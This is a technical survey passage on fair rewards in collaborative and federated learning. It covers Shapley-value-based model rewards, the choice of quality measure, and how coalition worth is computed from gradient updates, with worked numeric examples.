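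Weak efficiency can also weaken the top contributor's incentive to share data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a participant who is sure to receive the best model needs to contribute only enough to stay in first place. In the two-party example, party 1 could hold back records that duplicate party 2's. Its own data would then be worth 6, the joint model would still be worth 8, and the Shapley values would become 4.5 and 3.5. Party 1 would still receive a model worth 8, and at ρ = 1 party 2's reward would rise from 4.8 to 6.2. Strict monotonicity allows party 1's reward to stay the same because it exempts a participant whose reward cannot rise further.

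Unlike Shapley's axioms, the conditions also don't single out one rule. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* proves that a measure based on relative improvements meets slightly weaker versions of them. Filter and colleagues get a unique rule by adding a condition they call balanced reciprocity, which requires that any two participants gain equally from each other's presence. Myerson's characterisation of the Shapley value uses the same idea, but with efficiency where Filter and colleagues use weak efficiency. They also require that a participant outside a coalition get its own standalone worth.

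For the hospitals, their rule works up from small coalitions.

1. A and C would be worth 24 and 12 alone and make a 36-point model together. Each must gain the same amount and one must reach 36, so both gain 12 and end up with 36 and 24. B and C get the same pair of rewards, and A and B get 30 each.
2. In the full coalition, A's gain from C's presence is $r_A - 30$, and C's gain from A's presence is $r_C - 24$. These must be equal, so C gets 6 points less than A.
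3. A and B are interchangeable and get the same, so they must be the ones who reach 42. C gets 36.

The power rule also gives C 36 points if ρ is about 0.69. But if only A and C took part, the same ρ would give C about 22 points instead of 24. Filter and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no single ρ balances every pair in every coalition. Balanced reciprocity is a reasonable condition for institutions that might threaten to leave, because it means neither member of a pair has more to lose than the other. But under Filter and colleagues' rule, two participants can get equal rewards even though one has the better standalone model, which the original version of strict desirability forbids.

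### Lowering quality by adding noise

Once the rule has set a target quality for each participant's model, the server has to produce models that meet those targets. Sim and colleagues use all the pooled records and add noise to some of them. The server could instead train each model on a suitable subset of the records, but the number of subsets is enormous and perhaps none gives exactly the right quality.

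Each record has inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and an output to predict, such as how far a disease has progressed. To make participant i's model, the server leaves i's own records as they are and adds Gaussian noise to the outputs in everyone else's records. The model is worth v(N) with no noise, and only as much as the model i could make alone with infinite noise, because the others' records then carry no information. The server searches numerically for the amount of noise between these extremes that gives the model its target value, and repeats this for every participant.

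The method needs to leave i's own records clean, because otherwise i could improve its reward by retraining on them itself. Leaving them clean also means that the method can't produce a model worth less than i's standalone model, so it couldn't reach a target of 4.8 for party 2.

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, use a version in which the server adds noise to summaries of the data instead of the records. They found that with some random draws, more noise could raise the measured worth of a model, which makes the right amount hard to find. Two draws of the same amount of noise could also give models of quite different usefulness. Their replacement adds no noise and gives all the data less weight. A weight of 1 gives the full joint model, a weight of 0 gives whatever the participants assumed before seeing any data, and the measured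 worth rises steadily with the weight. On all three datasets they tried, these models predicted better than noisy models of the same measured worth.

### Three parties with artificial data

The clearest test in the 2020 paper uses the Friedman function, a standard artificial formula that computes an output from several inputs. Three parties each had 250 data points. Party 1's points covered the full range of the first input, party 2's only the lower half and party 3's only the upper half, so parties 2 and 3 had complementary data.

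Sim and colleagues measured worth by information gain, roughly how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model. The Shapley values for parties 1, 2 and 3 were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78, which add up to a joint worth of 94.59. At ρ = 1, party 1 receives a model worth the full 94.59, party 2 one worth about 80.0 and party 3 one worth about 84.2. Each party's model is worth more than the one it would have alone, so individual rationality holds without adjustment.

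Individual rationality does not guarantee stability. At ρ = 1, each party prefers the project to working alone, but parties 2 and 3 could make a better model together than the rule gives either of them, so both would gain by leaving party 1. As ρ falls, the rewards of parties 2 and 3 rise, and the rewards become stable once party 3's model is as good as the one it could make with party 2. Party 1 keeps the best model throughout.

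Sim and colleagues also tested predictions on 800 new data points. They scored each model by how low a probability it assigned to the true answers, so a lower score is better and a confident mistake raises the score sharply. As ρ fell, the parties' models increased in measured worth and their predictions improved.

### When a better reward predicts worse

The results on real data were less tidy. Sim and colleagues divided each of two datasets, records of 442 diabetes patients and a set of California house prices, among three parties in many random ways. They gave each party a different range of one input, as if hospitals served patients of different ages. They compared each party's reward with its standalone model, counting only the divisions in which the rewards satisfied individual rationality.

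Most parties received a model that predicted better than their standalone model. But around 15% of the time it predicted worse, even though its measured worth was higher. Some parties with low Shapley values also received models that predicted better than the top contributor's. Part of this may be chance, since the method adds random noise.

Sim and colleagues found three other causes. The first is an unsuitable type of model. More data make such a model more confident without making it more accurate, and the score penalizes confident errors. When they deliberately used a poor model for the diabetes data, the number of cases with better predictions fell from 631 to 388, out of at most 750. The second cause is a starting assumption that is already close to the truth, and the third is a party with plenty of data of its own. In both situations there is little left to gain, and a small error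 can outweigh the gain.

They reply that parties collaborate precisely when none of them can train a good model alone. That seems right for small hospitals, but it is less reassuring for the large bank with good data, whose reluctance to join is a main reason for unequal rewards. Such a participant has the least to gain, so it is the most likely to end up with a worse model than its own. Individual rationality guarantees that the model a participant receives is worth at least as much as its own by the chosen measure. This protects the participant only as far as the measure reflects the quality of the predictions it cares about.

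### When a new participant makes the model worse

The scheme also assumes that worth is monotonic: adding a participant to a coalition never lowers the coalition's worth. Sim and colleagues need this assumption to ensure that Shapley values and the bounds on ρ are never negative, and that their shortcut for stability works. They also want everyone in one coalition because, under this assumption, the largest pool of data gives the best model. Monotonicity is mathematically guaranteed for information gain but not for test accuracy.

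Uneven data are the main reason to doubt the assumption in federated learning. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026) derives a formula for a shared model's error on new data. In this formula, extra participants lower the error by supplying more data but raise it by adding differences between participants. Past some point, the increase can outweigh the reduction. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) gives a geometric reason. If different parameters fit each participant's data best, a single model is a compromise that may be far from all of them, and a few very unusual participants can pull it away from the parameters that suit the others.

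*ICBAC* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in supply chains, also provides some experimental support. It compared coalitions that members formed by preference with random coalitions and with a single coalition of everyone. The coalitions formed by preference did better, and the gap was wider when data were uneven. Because the paper tested its own method in one application, the result shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

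The hospital table can show what goes wrong. Suppose C's scanners differ so much from the others' that adding its data lowers the value of any existing model by 3 points. A and B are still worth 24 each and 30 together, and C is still worth 12 alone. But each pair that includes C is now worth 21, and all three together are worth 27. The Shapley values are 12.5 each for A and B, and 2 for C.

At ρ = 1, C gets a model worth 4.3, far below its standalone 12. Lowering ρ to about 0.44 raises C's model to 12. However, no value of ρ makes the outcome stable, because A and B could get a 30-point model by leaving, and they never get more than 27 by staying.

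If C's data lowered the other models by 9 points instead of 3, its Shapley value would be −2. The proportional rule would then assign it a model worse than an untrained one, and raising its value to a power such as 0.5 would not give a real number. Sim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their paper on private collaboration, where worth is monotonic only on average. They never saw a negative contribution in their experiments, but they suggest giving more weight to contributions that aren't negative, such as what a participant adds to the empty coalition. This would give C a usable reward, but A and B would still want to leave.

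A more thorough repair is to define a coalition's worth as the worth of the best model any subset of its members could train. Worth is then monotonic by definition. In the 3-point example, the full coalition is worth 30 again because the server can ignore C's data. C's Shapley value is 4, which credits it for what it could do alone. Any ρ up to about 0.78 makes the rewards individually rational and stable. However, the server has to find the best subset, and C would receive a degraded copy of a model trained only on A's and B's patients. If C's patients are that different, C may be better off training alone or with similar hospitals than being forced into one coalition with everyone.

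### A trusted party with all the data

Sim and colleagues assume that participants are honest and that a trusted central party collects everyone's data, and they name two commercial data-sharing platforms that could play this role. The central party uses the records to calculate the value of each coalition's data, and it adds noise to the output values in the records to make the rewards. In federated learning, the server can do neither because the records never leave their owners.

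Their later work on privacy partly addresses this. Each participant sends the server a single summary of its data with privacy noise already added, and the server computes both the worths and the rewards from these summaries. But this requires a model that the server can fit from a fixed summary, which excludes most neural networks. The participants also share information only once, so nobody sees the joint model before the server decides the rewards, unlike in ordinary federated learning.

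In their work on truthfulness, Sim and colleagues also leave the federated setting to future work, because repeated rounds change both how to value contributions and how to distribute rewards. A federated server can still use the power rule to set a target quality for each participant, but it needs other ways to estimate v(S) and to reach the target.

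## Choosing how model quality and improvement are measured

The participants have to agree on how to score a model's quality before a server can estimate what a coalition is worth. Two reasonable ways of scoring the same models can rank the participants differently. The Shapley axioms don't determine which one to use, because they apply to any assignment of worths to coalitions.

### The same models on two scales

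Suppose participants X, Y and Z train a classifier together, and an untrained model is wrong half the time. A model's worth can be measured by the percentage points of accuracy it has gained, which is 50 minus its error rate. It can also be measured by ln(50/error), the natural logarithm of the factor by which the error has fallen, so that every halving of the error adds the same amount, 0.69.

| Coalition | Error (%) | Accuracy gained | ln(50/error) |
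|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 30 | 20 | 0.51 |
| Y | 40 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Z | 45 | 5 | 0.11 |
| X and Y | 25 | 25 | 0.69 |
| X and Z | 10 | 40 | 1.61 |
| Y and Z | 5 | 45 | 2.30 |
| X, Y and Z | 4 | 46 | 2.53 |

The Shapley values are 15.3 for X, 12.8 for Y and 17.8 for Z when measured by accuracy, and 0.57, 0.78 and 1.18 when measured by the logarithm. Z ranks first under both measures, but X ranks second under accuracy and third under the logarithm. Both sets of values satisfy all four axioms.

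With three participants, the difference between X's value and Y's simplifies to

$$\phi_X - \phi_Y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(X) - v(Y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(XZ) - v(YZ)\big]$$

X's model has an error of 30% when X trains alone, and Y's has an error of 40%. When each trains with Z instead, X's model has an error of 10% and Y's has an error of 5%. Their ranking therefore depends on whether going from 40% to 30% is a bigger improvement than going from 10% to 5%. The first step is bigger in percentage points (10 against 5), but the second is bigger as a ratio, because it cuts the error in half rather than by a quarter.

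The choice of scale therefore changes the models that X and Y receive. Suppose the server makes rewards proportional to Shapley values and gives Z the joint model. With the accuracy scale, X receives a model with an error of 10.4% and Y receives one with an error of 16.9%. With the logarithmic scale, the errors are 14.6% for X's model and 9.4% for Y's.

The choice of measure can also change which participant ranks first. Hospitals A, B and C had Shapley values of 15, 15 and 12 when worth was measured by accuracy. They could instead measure a model by the number of patients it diagnoses per mistake, which is 2 for an untrained model and 12.5 for their joint model. If worth is the increase over 2, A and B each have a Shapley value of about 3.3, and C has 3.8. C would then receive the joint model instead of one that is right 83.6% of the time.

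Some rankings don't depend on the scale. If every coalition would do at least as well with participant i as with participant j, then i ranks at least as high as j on any scale that gives better models higher numbers. Leave-one-out rankings never depend on the scale, as Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Leave-one-out only compares the models built without each participant, and their order is the same on every such scale.

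The Shapley value averages differences in worth, so it needs a scale on which equal differences are equally valuable. Accuracy is a good choice if every avoided mistake matters equally, but not if, for example, a regulator allows only models with an error of 5% or less. Then only YZ and XYZ are worth anything, and X becomes a null player, although it has the best standalone model of the three.

### How far rankings move on real data

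Two studies tested this on real datasets, though they valued individual training examples rather than federated participants. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, took 100 training examples from each of eight datasets. They changed only the measure of worth, keeping the training method, test set and sampled joining orders the same. They compared the resulting rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

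They first compared Shapley rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to −0.47 on another. The correlation between rankings based on accuracy and on log-loss, which also takes a model's confidence into account, ranged from 0.67 to −0.59. The dataset with the 0.95 correlation for accuracy and F1 was one of two with the −0.59 correlation for accuracy and log-loss, so agreement between one pair of measures doesn't guarantee agreement between another.

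Rankings of hospitals are probably more stable than rankings of single examples. A single example barely changes a model, so small differences decide the example's rank, whereas a hospital contributes thousands of records. But hospitals with similar Shapley values could easily change places, as X and Y do.

Diehl and Wilson also examined how to score coalitions that are too small to train the model properly. They give the example of an ordinary regression on 100 variables, which has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The analyst could use a simpler method for these coalitions or treat them as worth nothing, and both choices are defensible. On a credit dataset, changing the size below which a coalition counts as untrained could shift the median data point's payout by about five times the average payout. Federated learning has the same problem when a participant, such as a small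 clinic, can't train the model alone, because its standalone worth counts toward its Shapley value with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of participants.

Whoever calculates the values could also manipulate them. Diehl and Wilson show that an evaluator can, with little extra computation, search a list of defensible measures for the one that most favors a chosen group. Most of the computation goes into training the coalitions' models, and the evaluator can score the same models with each measure. The participants can prevent this by fixing the measure before anyone sees the results.

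### Accuracy, loss and information gain

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right, regardless of its confidence. If two models assign probabilities of 51% and 99% to a patient's true diagnosis, both are right and get the same score. Log-loss is instead ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the true answer. The first model's loss is 0.67 and the second's is 0.01, while a model that gave the true answer only a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. With log-loss, a coalition's worth is the reduction in average loss compared with an untrained model. Neither measure distinguishes a missed illness from a false alarm unless the participants also agree on how much weight to give each error.

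Both measures need test cases with known answers. Sim and colleagues avoided this in their 2020 scheme by using information gain,

$$v(S) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_S)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_S$ is the coalition's data, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The participants don't need to agree on test patients, but they do need to agree on a type of model and on how uncertain its parameters are before training.

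A participant can raise its information gain with duplicated or made-up data. Suppose the model has one unknown parameter, with a variance of 1 before any data arrive, and each record is a reading of it with random error, also of variance 1. After n readings the variance is 1/(1 + n), and the information gain is ½ ln(1 + n). A hospital with three readings scores 0.69. If it uploads each reading twice and the server treats them as six separate readings, it scores 0.97. The formula depends only on the number of readings, so a hospital that made up all three would still score 0.69.

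In more complicated models the values can matter, but duplicates are still a problem because they can raise information gain, as Sim and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 work on truthfulness. Even with honest participants, a model with more information sometimes predicted worse. Sim and colleagues wrote in 2020 that validation accuracy would be preferable if all parties could agree on the validation data.

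| Measure | What participants must agree on | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | test cases and their correct answers | confidence, and the cost of different mistakes |
| Log-loss | test cases and their correct answers | the cost of different mistakes |
| Information gain | a type of model and its starting assumptions | whether predictions are right, and whom the model will serve |

### Whose patients are in the test set

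Sim and colleagues doubt that the parties could agree on a test set. They describe two private hospitals that train a diabetes model together. One mainly wants accurate predictions for women, and the other for young patients. Whoever chooses the test patients decides how much each group counts. The patients a hospital treats may also change after training. In their later work on privacy, they expect the same disagreement between competing healthcare firms.

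The choice of test data can reverse the participants' ranking. Suppose hospital P's data raise accuracy by 30 points for young patients and do nothing for older ones, while hospital Q's data raise it by 20 points for older patients only. If half of the test patients are young, the Shapley values are 15 for P and 10 for Q. If 40% are young, both values are 12, and if 30% are young, they are 9 for P and 14 for Q.

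Federated schemes usually avoid a negotiation by having the server hold a fixed validation set, which Kuznetsov and Wang call standard for methods based on the Shapley value. The server's operator then chooses the test data. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an alternative in which each participant generates artificial test cases that resemble its own data and the server combines them. The participants still have to decide how many cases each may supply. If the number grows with dataset size, large participants will be tested mostly on patients like their own.

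Hospitals might also add noise to real test records to protect privacy. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the inputs of the validation cases and left the training data unchanged. They valued single training examples for a nearest-neighbor model, which classifies a case by the most similar training examples. As the noise grew, the examples' Shapley values shrank towards zero and fewer were positive. The noise changed which examples were nearest to each validation case, and therefore which ones got credit.

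If all the values shrank by the same factor, model rewards would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between Shapley values. But the effect differed between test cases near the boundary between two classes and those far from it. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the two groups separately. This correction needs summary figures from the clean validation set, so it helps only if someone can calculate them without revealing the records.

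A further problem is that participants who know the test set can tailor their data to it. According to Sim and colleagues, a participant could discard records that don't resemble the test cases and so raise its score. Their solution is to keep the test set secret and define worth as

$$v(S) = \log p(T \mid D_S) - \log p(T)$$

where T is the hidden test set and p is the probability that the model gives to it, with and without the coalition's data. They prove that a participant then maximizes its expected Shapley value by submitting its true data, as long as the others are truthful too. The proof covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities for their parameters. The participants must agree on the model, and the test data must actually follow it.

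The logarithm matters because it penalizes overconfident predictions. Suppose a hospital's true data imply that a patient has an 80% chance of being ill. A model that predicts 80% has an expected log score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, about −0.50. If the hospital duplicates its records until the model predicts 99%, the expected score drops to −0.93. Accuracy would stay the same, since the model predicts illness either way. Sim and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy may not reward truthfulness even on a hidden test set, because a participant can alter its data without changing the most likely answer.

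### More than one kind of quality

The measures so far all assess how well the model predicts. Pejo scored participants on three other qualities. Reliability is the share of test cases in which the model's answer stays the same after random noise is added to the input. Resilience is the share of correctly classified cases that stay correct when an attacker makes small changes to the input. Group fairness is how close the model comes to giving a particular answer at the same rate for a sensitive group as for everyone else.

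Pejo ran these tests with 4 and with 20 participants on census records, small images and film reviews, but did not test fairness on the reviews. Some participants helped accuracy but harmed reliability or resilience, and others did the reverse.

Pejo's conclusion that the scores are largely independent needs qualification. With 20 participants, none of the 16 correlations between the accuracy ranking and another ranking exceeded 0.1 in magnitude, but with 4 participants, 11 did. On images divided unevenly among 4 participants, those who contributed more to accuracy tended to contribute less to resilience, with a correlation of −0.39. Reliability and resilience were also positively correlated, with coefficients above 0.5.

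The correlation between accuracy and resilience also depended on the scoring method. For 20 participants with uneven image data, it was −0.03 with approximate Shapley values and −0.55 with leave-one-out scores. Neither correlation supports using accuracy as a substitute for resilience, though the two appeared unrelated only with the Shapley values.

A consortium that cares about several qualities could combine them in a weighted sum. Tamine and colleagues note that additivity makes this simple. If worth is 70% accuracy and 30% resilience, a participant's Shapley value is 70% of its Shapley value for accuracy plus 30% of its Shapley value for resilience. The server can publish the separate scores, and the participants can debate the weights.

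However, a model that gives every patient the same answer would score perfectly on all three of Pejo's extra measures. This may help explain why reliability and resilience on the image data fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 later, as the model learned to tell images apart. If resilience were the only measure of worth, training by the full coalition would have reduced the model's worth, leaving no gain for the Shapley value to divide. These measures are therefore more useful alongside accuracy than in place of it.

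### Measuring improvement as a ratio

Participants can also agree on the worth of every model and still disagree about how to measure an improvement. The ordinary Shapley value subtracts the old worth from the new one. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, by Filter, Möller and Özçep, divides instead. When participant i joins coalition S, its relative contribution is

$$\Delta_i(S) = \frac{v(S \cup \{i\})}{v(S)} - 1$$

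or 0 if v(S) is 0. The ratio-based value averages this over all joining orders, and the rule with exponent ρ then turns the averages into rewards.

The paper motivates the change by comparing a participant who raises accuracy from 10% to 20% with one who raises it from 90% to 92%. It wrongly claims that the ordinary Shapley value would reward the second more. The first gain is 10 points and the second is 2, so both methods favor the first participant. A better example would compare a rise from 10% to 15% with one from 80% to 90%, because the second is larger in points but the first is larger as a ratio.

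A more serious problem is that the ratio-based value ignores what a participant can achieve alone, because it assigns zero for joining an empty coalition. Suppose party 1's data are worth 7, party 2's are worth 5, and together they are worth 7. Party 2 adds nothing to party 1, and its standalone 5 doesn't count, so its ratio-based value is 0 and it receives a worthless model at any ρ above 0. The ordinary Shapley value is 4.5 for party 1 and 2.5 for party 2, and with any ρ up to about 0.57, party 2 receives a model worth at least the 5 it can achieve alone.

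The paper's axioms conflict in this case. Its uselessness axiom covers any participant that adds nothing to the non-empty coalitions, so party 2 must get 0, but individual rationality requires that party 2 get at least 5. According to the paper, a suitable choice of ρ restores individual rationality, as it does for the ordinary value. Here, however, only ρ = 0 does so, and then no reward depends on contribution.

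The paper also argues that ratios are fairer to participants with few resources, but its formulas give the opposite result in its own example. Seven parties, numbered 1 to 7, have standalone models worth the square roots of their numbers, and a coalition is worth the square root of the sum of its members' numbers. At ρ = 1, the weakest party receives a model worth about 13% of the best one under the ratio-based value and about 22% under the ordinary value. Its standalone model is worth 19% of the best one, so under the ratio-based value it would do better by not joining.

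The example of X, Y and Z shows why weak participants can receive low values when improvement is measured as a ratio. With worth measured as accuracy gained, the ratio-based values are about 1.42 for X, 1.43 for Y and 1.03 for Z. Z comes last, although it was first on both earlier scales. Z's standalone model gains only 5 points, so X or Y is credited with multiplying that gain by 8 or 9 when it joins Z. Z is credited with a much smaller improvement for joining X or Y, though the partnership is the same.

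The paper correctly concludes that the axioms for model rewards don't single out one rule. But the ratio-based value isn't the best evidence for this, because it requires changing the axioms. Sim and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that other measures of contribution could replace the Shapley value in their scheme. One is the Banzhaf value, which averages a participant's marginal contributions, weighting every coalition equally.

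Replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value makes little difference for X, Y and Z. When worth is measured as accuracy gained and ρ = 1, the replacement lowers the error of Y's model from 16.9% to 15.4%. Keeping the Shapley value but measuring worth by ln(50/error) lowers the error to 9.4%.

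## Computing coalition worth from gradient updates instead of retraining

The earlier examples began with a table of how good a model each coalition would produce. The most direct way to fill in such a table is to run federated training separately for every coalition and test each resulting model. The test result is the coalition's retrained worth. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) calls this the retraining game.

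With n participants, computing every coalition's worth by retraining takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs, or 7 for three hospitals and 31 for five. Each hospital would take part in about half of them, mostly to train models that nobody intends to use. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple image model to compare its scores with exact Shapley values because the exact values require so much computation. Retraining is practical for a handful of institutions with a small model, but not for larger federations.

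Most methods therefore use reconstructed worth. The server trains the model once, keeps every participant's updates, and combines only the updates from a coalition's members to estimate the model they would have produced. Song, Tong and Wei proposed this in 2019. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, credit them with shifting the computation from training models to testing them. Participants do no extra work, but the server must see each update separately, which encryption can prevent.

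### Scoring one round at a time

*A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual form of the method, in which the server does the following in each round t:

1. It tests the current model $w_t$ and records its loss, $\ell(w_t)$.
2. It collects the updates of the participants it has called in this round.
3. For every coalition S of those participants, it combines the members' updates into one, $\Delta_t^S$, adds this to the current model and tests the result. The coalition's worth in this round is the drop in loss, $v_t(S) = \ell(w_t) - \ell(w_t + \Delta_t^S)$.
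4. It calculates each participant's Shapley value from these worths. Participants it didn't call get zero.
5. It combines all the updates into the real next model, $w_{t+1}$, and starts the next round.

A participant's final score is the sum of its scores over all rounds. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the server selected 10 of 100 participants in each of 25 rounds. Calculating the scores exactly in this setting takes one training run and 1,024 tests per round, or 25,600 tests in total. Retraining a model for every coalition of the 100 participants would take more than 10³⁰ training runs.

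Efficiency survives the change. In each round, the Shapley values add up to the worth of everyone who took part, which is the real drop in loss from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. When we add the rounds together, the losses in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_i \phi_i(v_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\ell(w_t) - \ell(w_{t+1})\big] = \ell(w_0) - \ell(w_T)$$

For example, if the loss falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25, the participants share an improvement of 3 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, which add up to the total improvement of 3.75.

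Most of the model's improvement usually comes in the early rounds, so they dominate the scores. Wang and colleagues rescaled the rounds to give them similar influence. This made it much easier to pick out participants with wrong labels, but the rescaled scores no longer satisfy efficiency or additivity. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, instead gave early rounds more weight, ignoring all rounds after a cutoff. The best cutoff varied between runs, from the first rounds to the last.

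### Two participants who pull in opposite directions

Reconstructed and retrained scores can add up to the same total but differ greatly for individual participants. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0, and its test loss is (w − 2)². In each round, participant A moves w halfway towards 4, and participant B moves it halfway towards 0. The server averages their updates, and training lasts two rounds.

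If both take part, A's first update is +2 and B's is 0, so w moves to 1. In the second round, A's update is +1.5 and B's is −0.5, so w moves to 1.5 and the loss is 0.25.

| Coalition | Path of w when retrained | Retrained worth | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Reconstructed worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| A and B | 0, 1, 1.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

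Computing coalition worth by retraining gives A a Shapley value of (3 + 3.75)/2 = 3.375 and B a value of (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375. Reconstructing it from gradient updates gives A 4.875 and B −1.125. Both pairs add up to 3.75.

The difference arises because every later update starts from a model that the others have already shaped. If A trained alone, it would overshoot the best value of 2 and end at 3, so B helps by holding it back. But the reconstruction never includes A's solo path. A's second update starts from w = 1 only because B made the first step smaller. A therefore benefits from that smaller step, while B loses credit for it. A's reconstructed worth of 4.75 is more than the starting loss of 4, so no real model could achieve it.

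Adding up the rounds is valid because, by additivity, the summed scores are exactly the Shapley values of the last column of the table, and they satisfy all four axioms for that column. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues argue that additivity matters little in federated learning because updates interact and build on each other, but additivity concerns adding tables of worths, which works however the updates interact. The problem is that the last column describes a different game from the retrained one. Kuznetsov and Wang acknowledge that treating worth as a sum over rounds assumes roughly independent gains in each round, an assumption that fails for A and B.

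Retrained and reconstructed worth are identical if training lasts one round and everyone takes part. They can differ after more rounds, especially when participants' data produce conflicting updates, and the difference directly affects rewards. With retrained worth and ρ = 1, B would receive a model worth about 0.42, which is better than its standalone model. B's score is negative with reconstructed worth, so the same rule would give it a model worse than the untrained one.

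The way the server combines a coalition's updates also affects the scores. Kuznetsov and Wang average the updates of the coalition's members. Under this rule, B scores −0.5 in round 1 even though its first update is zero, because averaging its update with A's halves A's step. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give each update the same weight in every coalition, as if absent participants had sent zeros. With fixed weights of one half, B would score 0 in round 1, and the final scores would be 4.125 for A and −0.375 for B. Both rules give the same model when everyone takes part, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one.

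### When the server calls only some participants

Servers often select only some participants in each round to reduce communication. The selected participants still share the round's whole gain, so efficiency holds, but symmetry does not.

Suppose D and E have identical data. The server calls D in the first round, and D's update cuts the loss from 2.0 to 1.0. It calls E in the second, and E's update cuts the loss from 1.0 to 0.8. D scores 1.0 and E scores 0.2, but their scores would have been reversed if the server had called E first. With ρ = 1, D would receive the final model, with a loss of 0.8, and E would receive one with a loss of 1.76.

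Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, used handwritten digits to measure how much scores can differ between participants with the same data. They gave two of ten participants identical data, selected three participants at random in each of ten rounds, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65% of the runs, one of the two participants scored less than half as much as the other.

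The two participants would have equal scores on average over many training runs, but a federation normally trains its model only once. If the server selects three of ten participants at random each round, it has a 47% chance of selecting exactly one of the two in any given round.

Wang and colleagues regard sensitivity to order as an advantage, because an early update often affects the model more than a late one. This is reasonable if the score is meant to describe a single training run. But an order-sensitive score is a poor basis for a reward, since E had no control over when the server selected it. The problem can be avoided if every participant takes part in every round, which is feasible for a few hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

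### Estimating what the others would have added

Fan and colleagues try to restore symmetry by estimating the missing contributions. They use a table with a row for each round and a column for each coalition. Each entry is the coalition's worth in that round. When the server calls three of ten participants, it can test only the 8 coalitions those three can form. The other 1,016 entries in the row are missing.

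The method relies on regularities in the table. A coalition's worth often changes little from one round to the next, and coalitions with similar data have similar worths. Fan and colleagues therefore describe each round by a short list of numbers, $a_t$, and each coalition by another list of the same length, $b_S$. They estimate an entry by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products:

$$v_t(S) \approx \sum_k a_{t,k}\, b_{S,k}$$

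A computer finds the lists that best fit the entries the server has tested, with a penalty for large numbers in the lists, and uses them to fill in the rest of the table. Recommender systems use the same technique. The computer then calculates the Shapley values from the completed table, so E gets credit for what it would have added in the first round.

If the completed table is accurate, participants with identical data get nearly identical scores. If the errors in each coalition's column add up to at most δ over all rounds, two such participants' scores differ by at most 4δ. Fan and colleagues state a tighter bound of 4δ/N, where N is the number of participants, but their proof supports only 4δ. The weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so each score can be off by up to 2δ regardless of N.

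The method has other limits. Every participant must take part in at least one round, because the server can't estimate the worth of a participant that has never sent an update. Fan and colleagues therefore assume one round in which everyone takes part. If the server normally selects three of ten participants, that round uses about as much communication as four ordinary rounds. They prove that short lists are enough for some simple models, such as regularized logistic regression, but have only experimental evidence for neural networks. The full table also has 2ᴺ columns, so for large federations they sample joining orders and include only the coalitions that occur in them. Even then, if the server selects 30% of participants per round, the method needs roughly three times as many tests as the ordinary per-round scores.

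The completed scores also no longer add up to the final improvement. Fan and colleagues accept this because they care only about relative contributions. The same reasoning applies to model rewards, because the power rule uses only the ratios between Shapley values.

In the experiments, participants with identical data got more similar scores on all four datasets. The scores also ranked participants by the amount of noise in their data almost as well as scores from the full table did. However, the full table also contains reconstructed worths. Completing it corrects for which participants were called, but does not change the difference between A's and B's two sets of scores.

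### Reducing the number of tests

If the server calls m participants in a round, an exact calculation takes 2ᵐ tests. Wang and colleagues reduce this by sampling random joining orders and averaging what each participant adds. To be within ε of the true values with probability 1 − δ, their formula requires

$$\frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

orders, where worths range from 0 to r and δ is now the chance of a larger error. For a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ten participants need about 1,200 orders of ten tests each. That is around 12,000 tests, far more than the 1,024 of an exact calculation. With twenty participants, sampling needs about 27,000 tests and an exact calculation over a million. The formula describes a worst case and smaller samples often suffice, but a small federation may as well calculate the values exactly.

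Wang and colleagues also describe group testing. The server tests random coalitions and estimates the difference between two participants' values by comparing coalitions that contain one of them but not the other. Once it has these differences, it can find every value by estimating one participant's value separately. For a fixed accuracy, the number of tests grows with (log m)² rather than m log m, which helps when the server calls on many participants at once.

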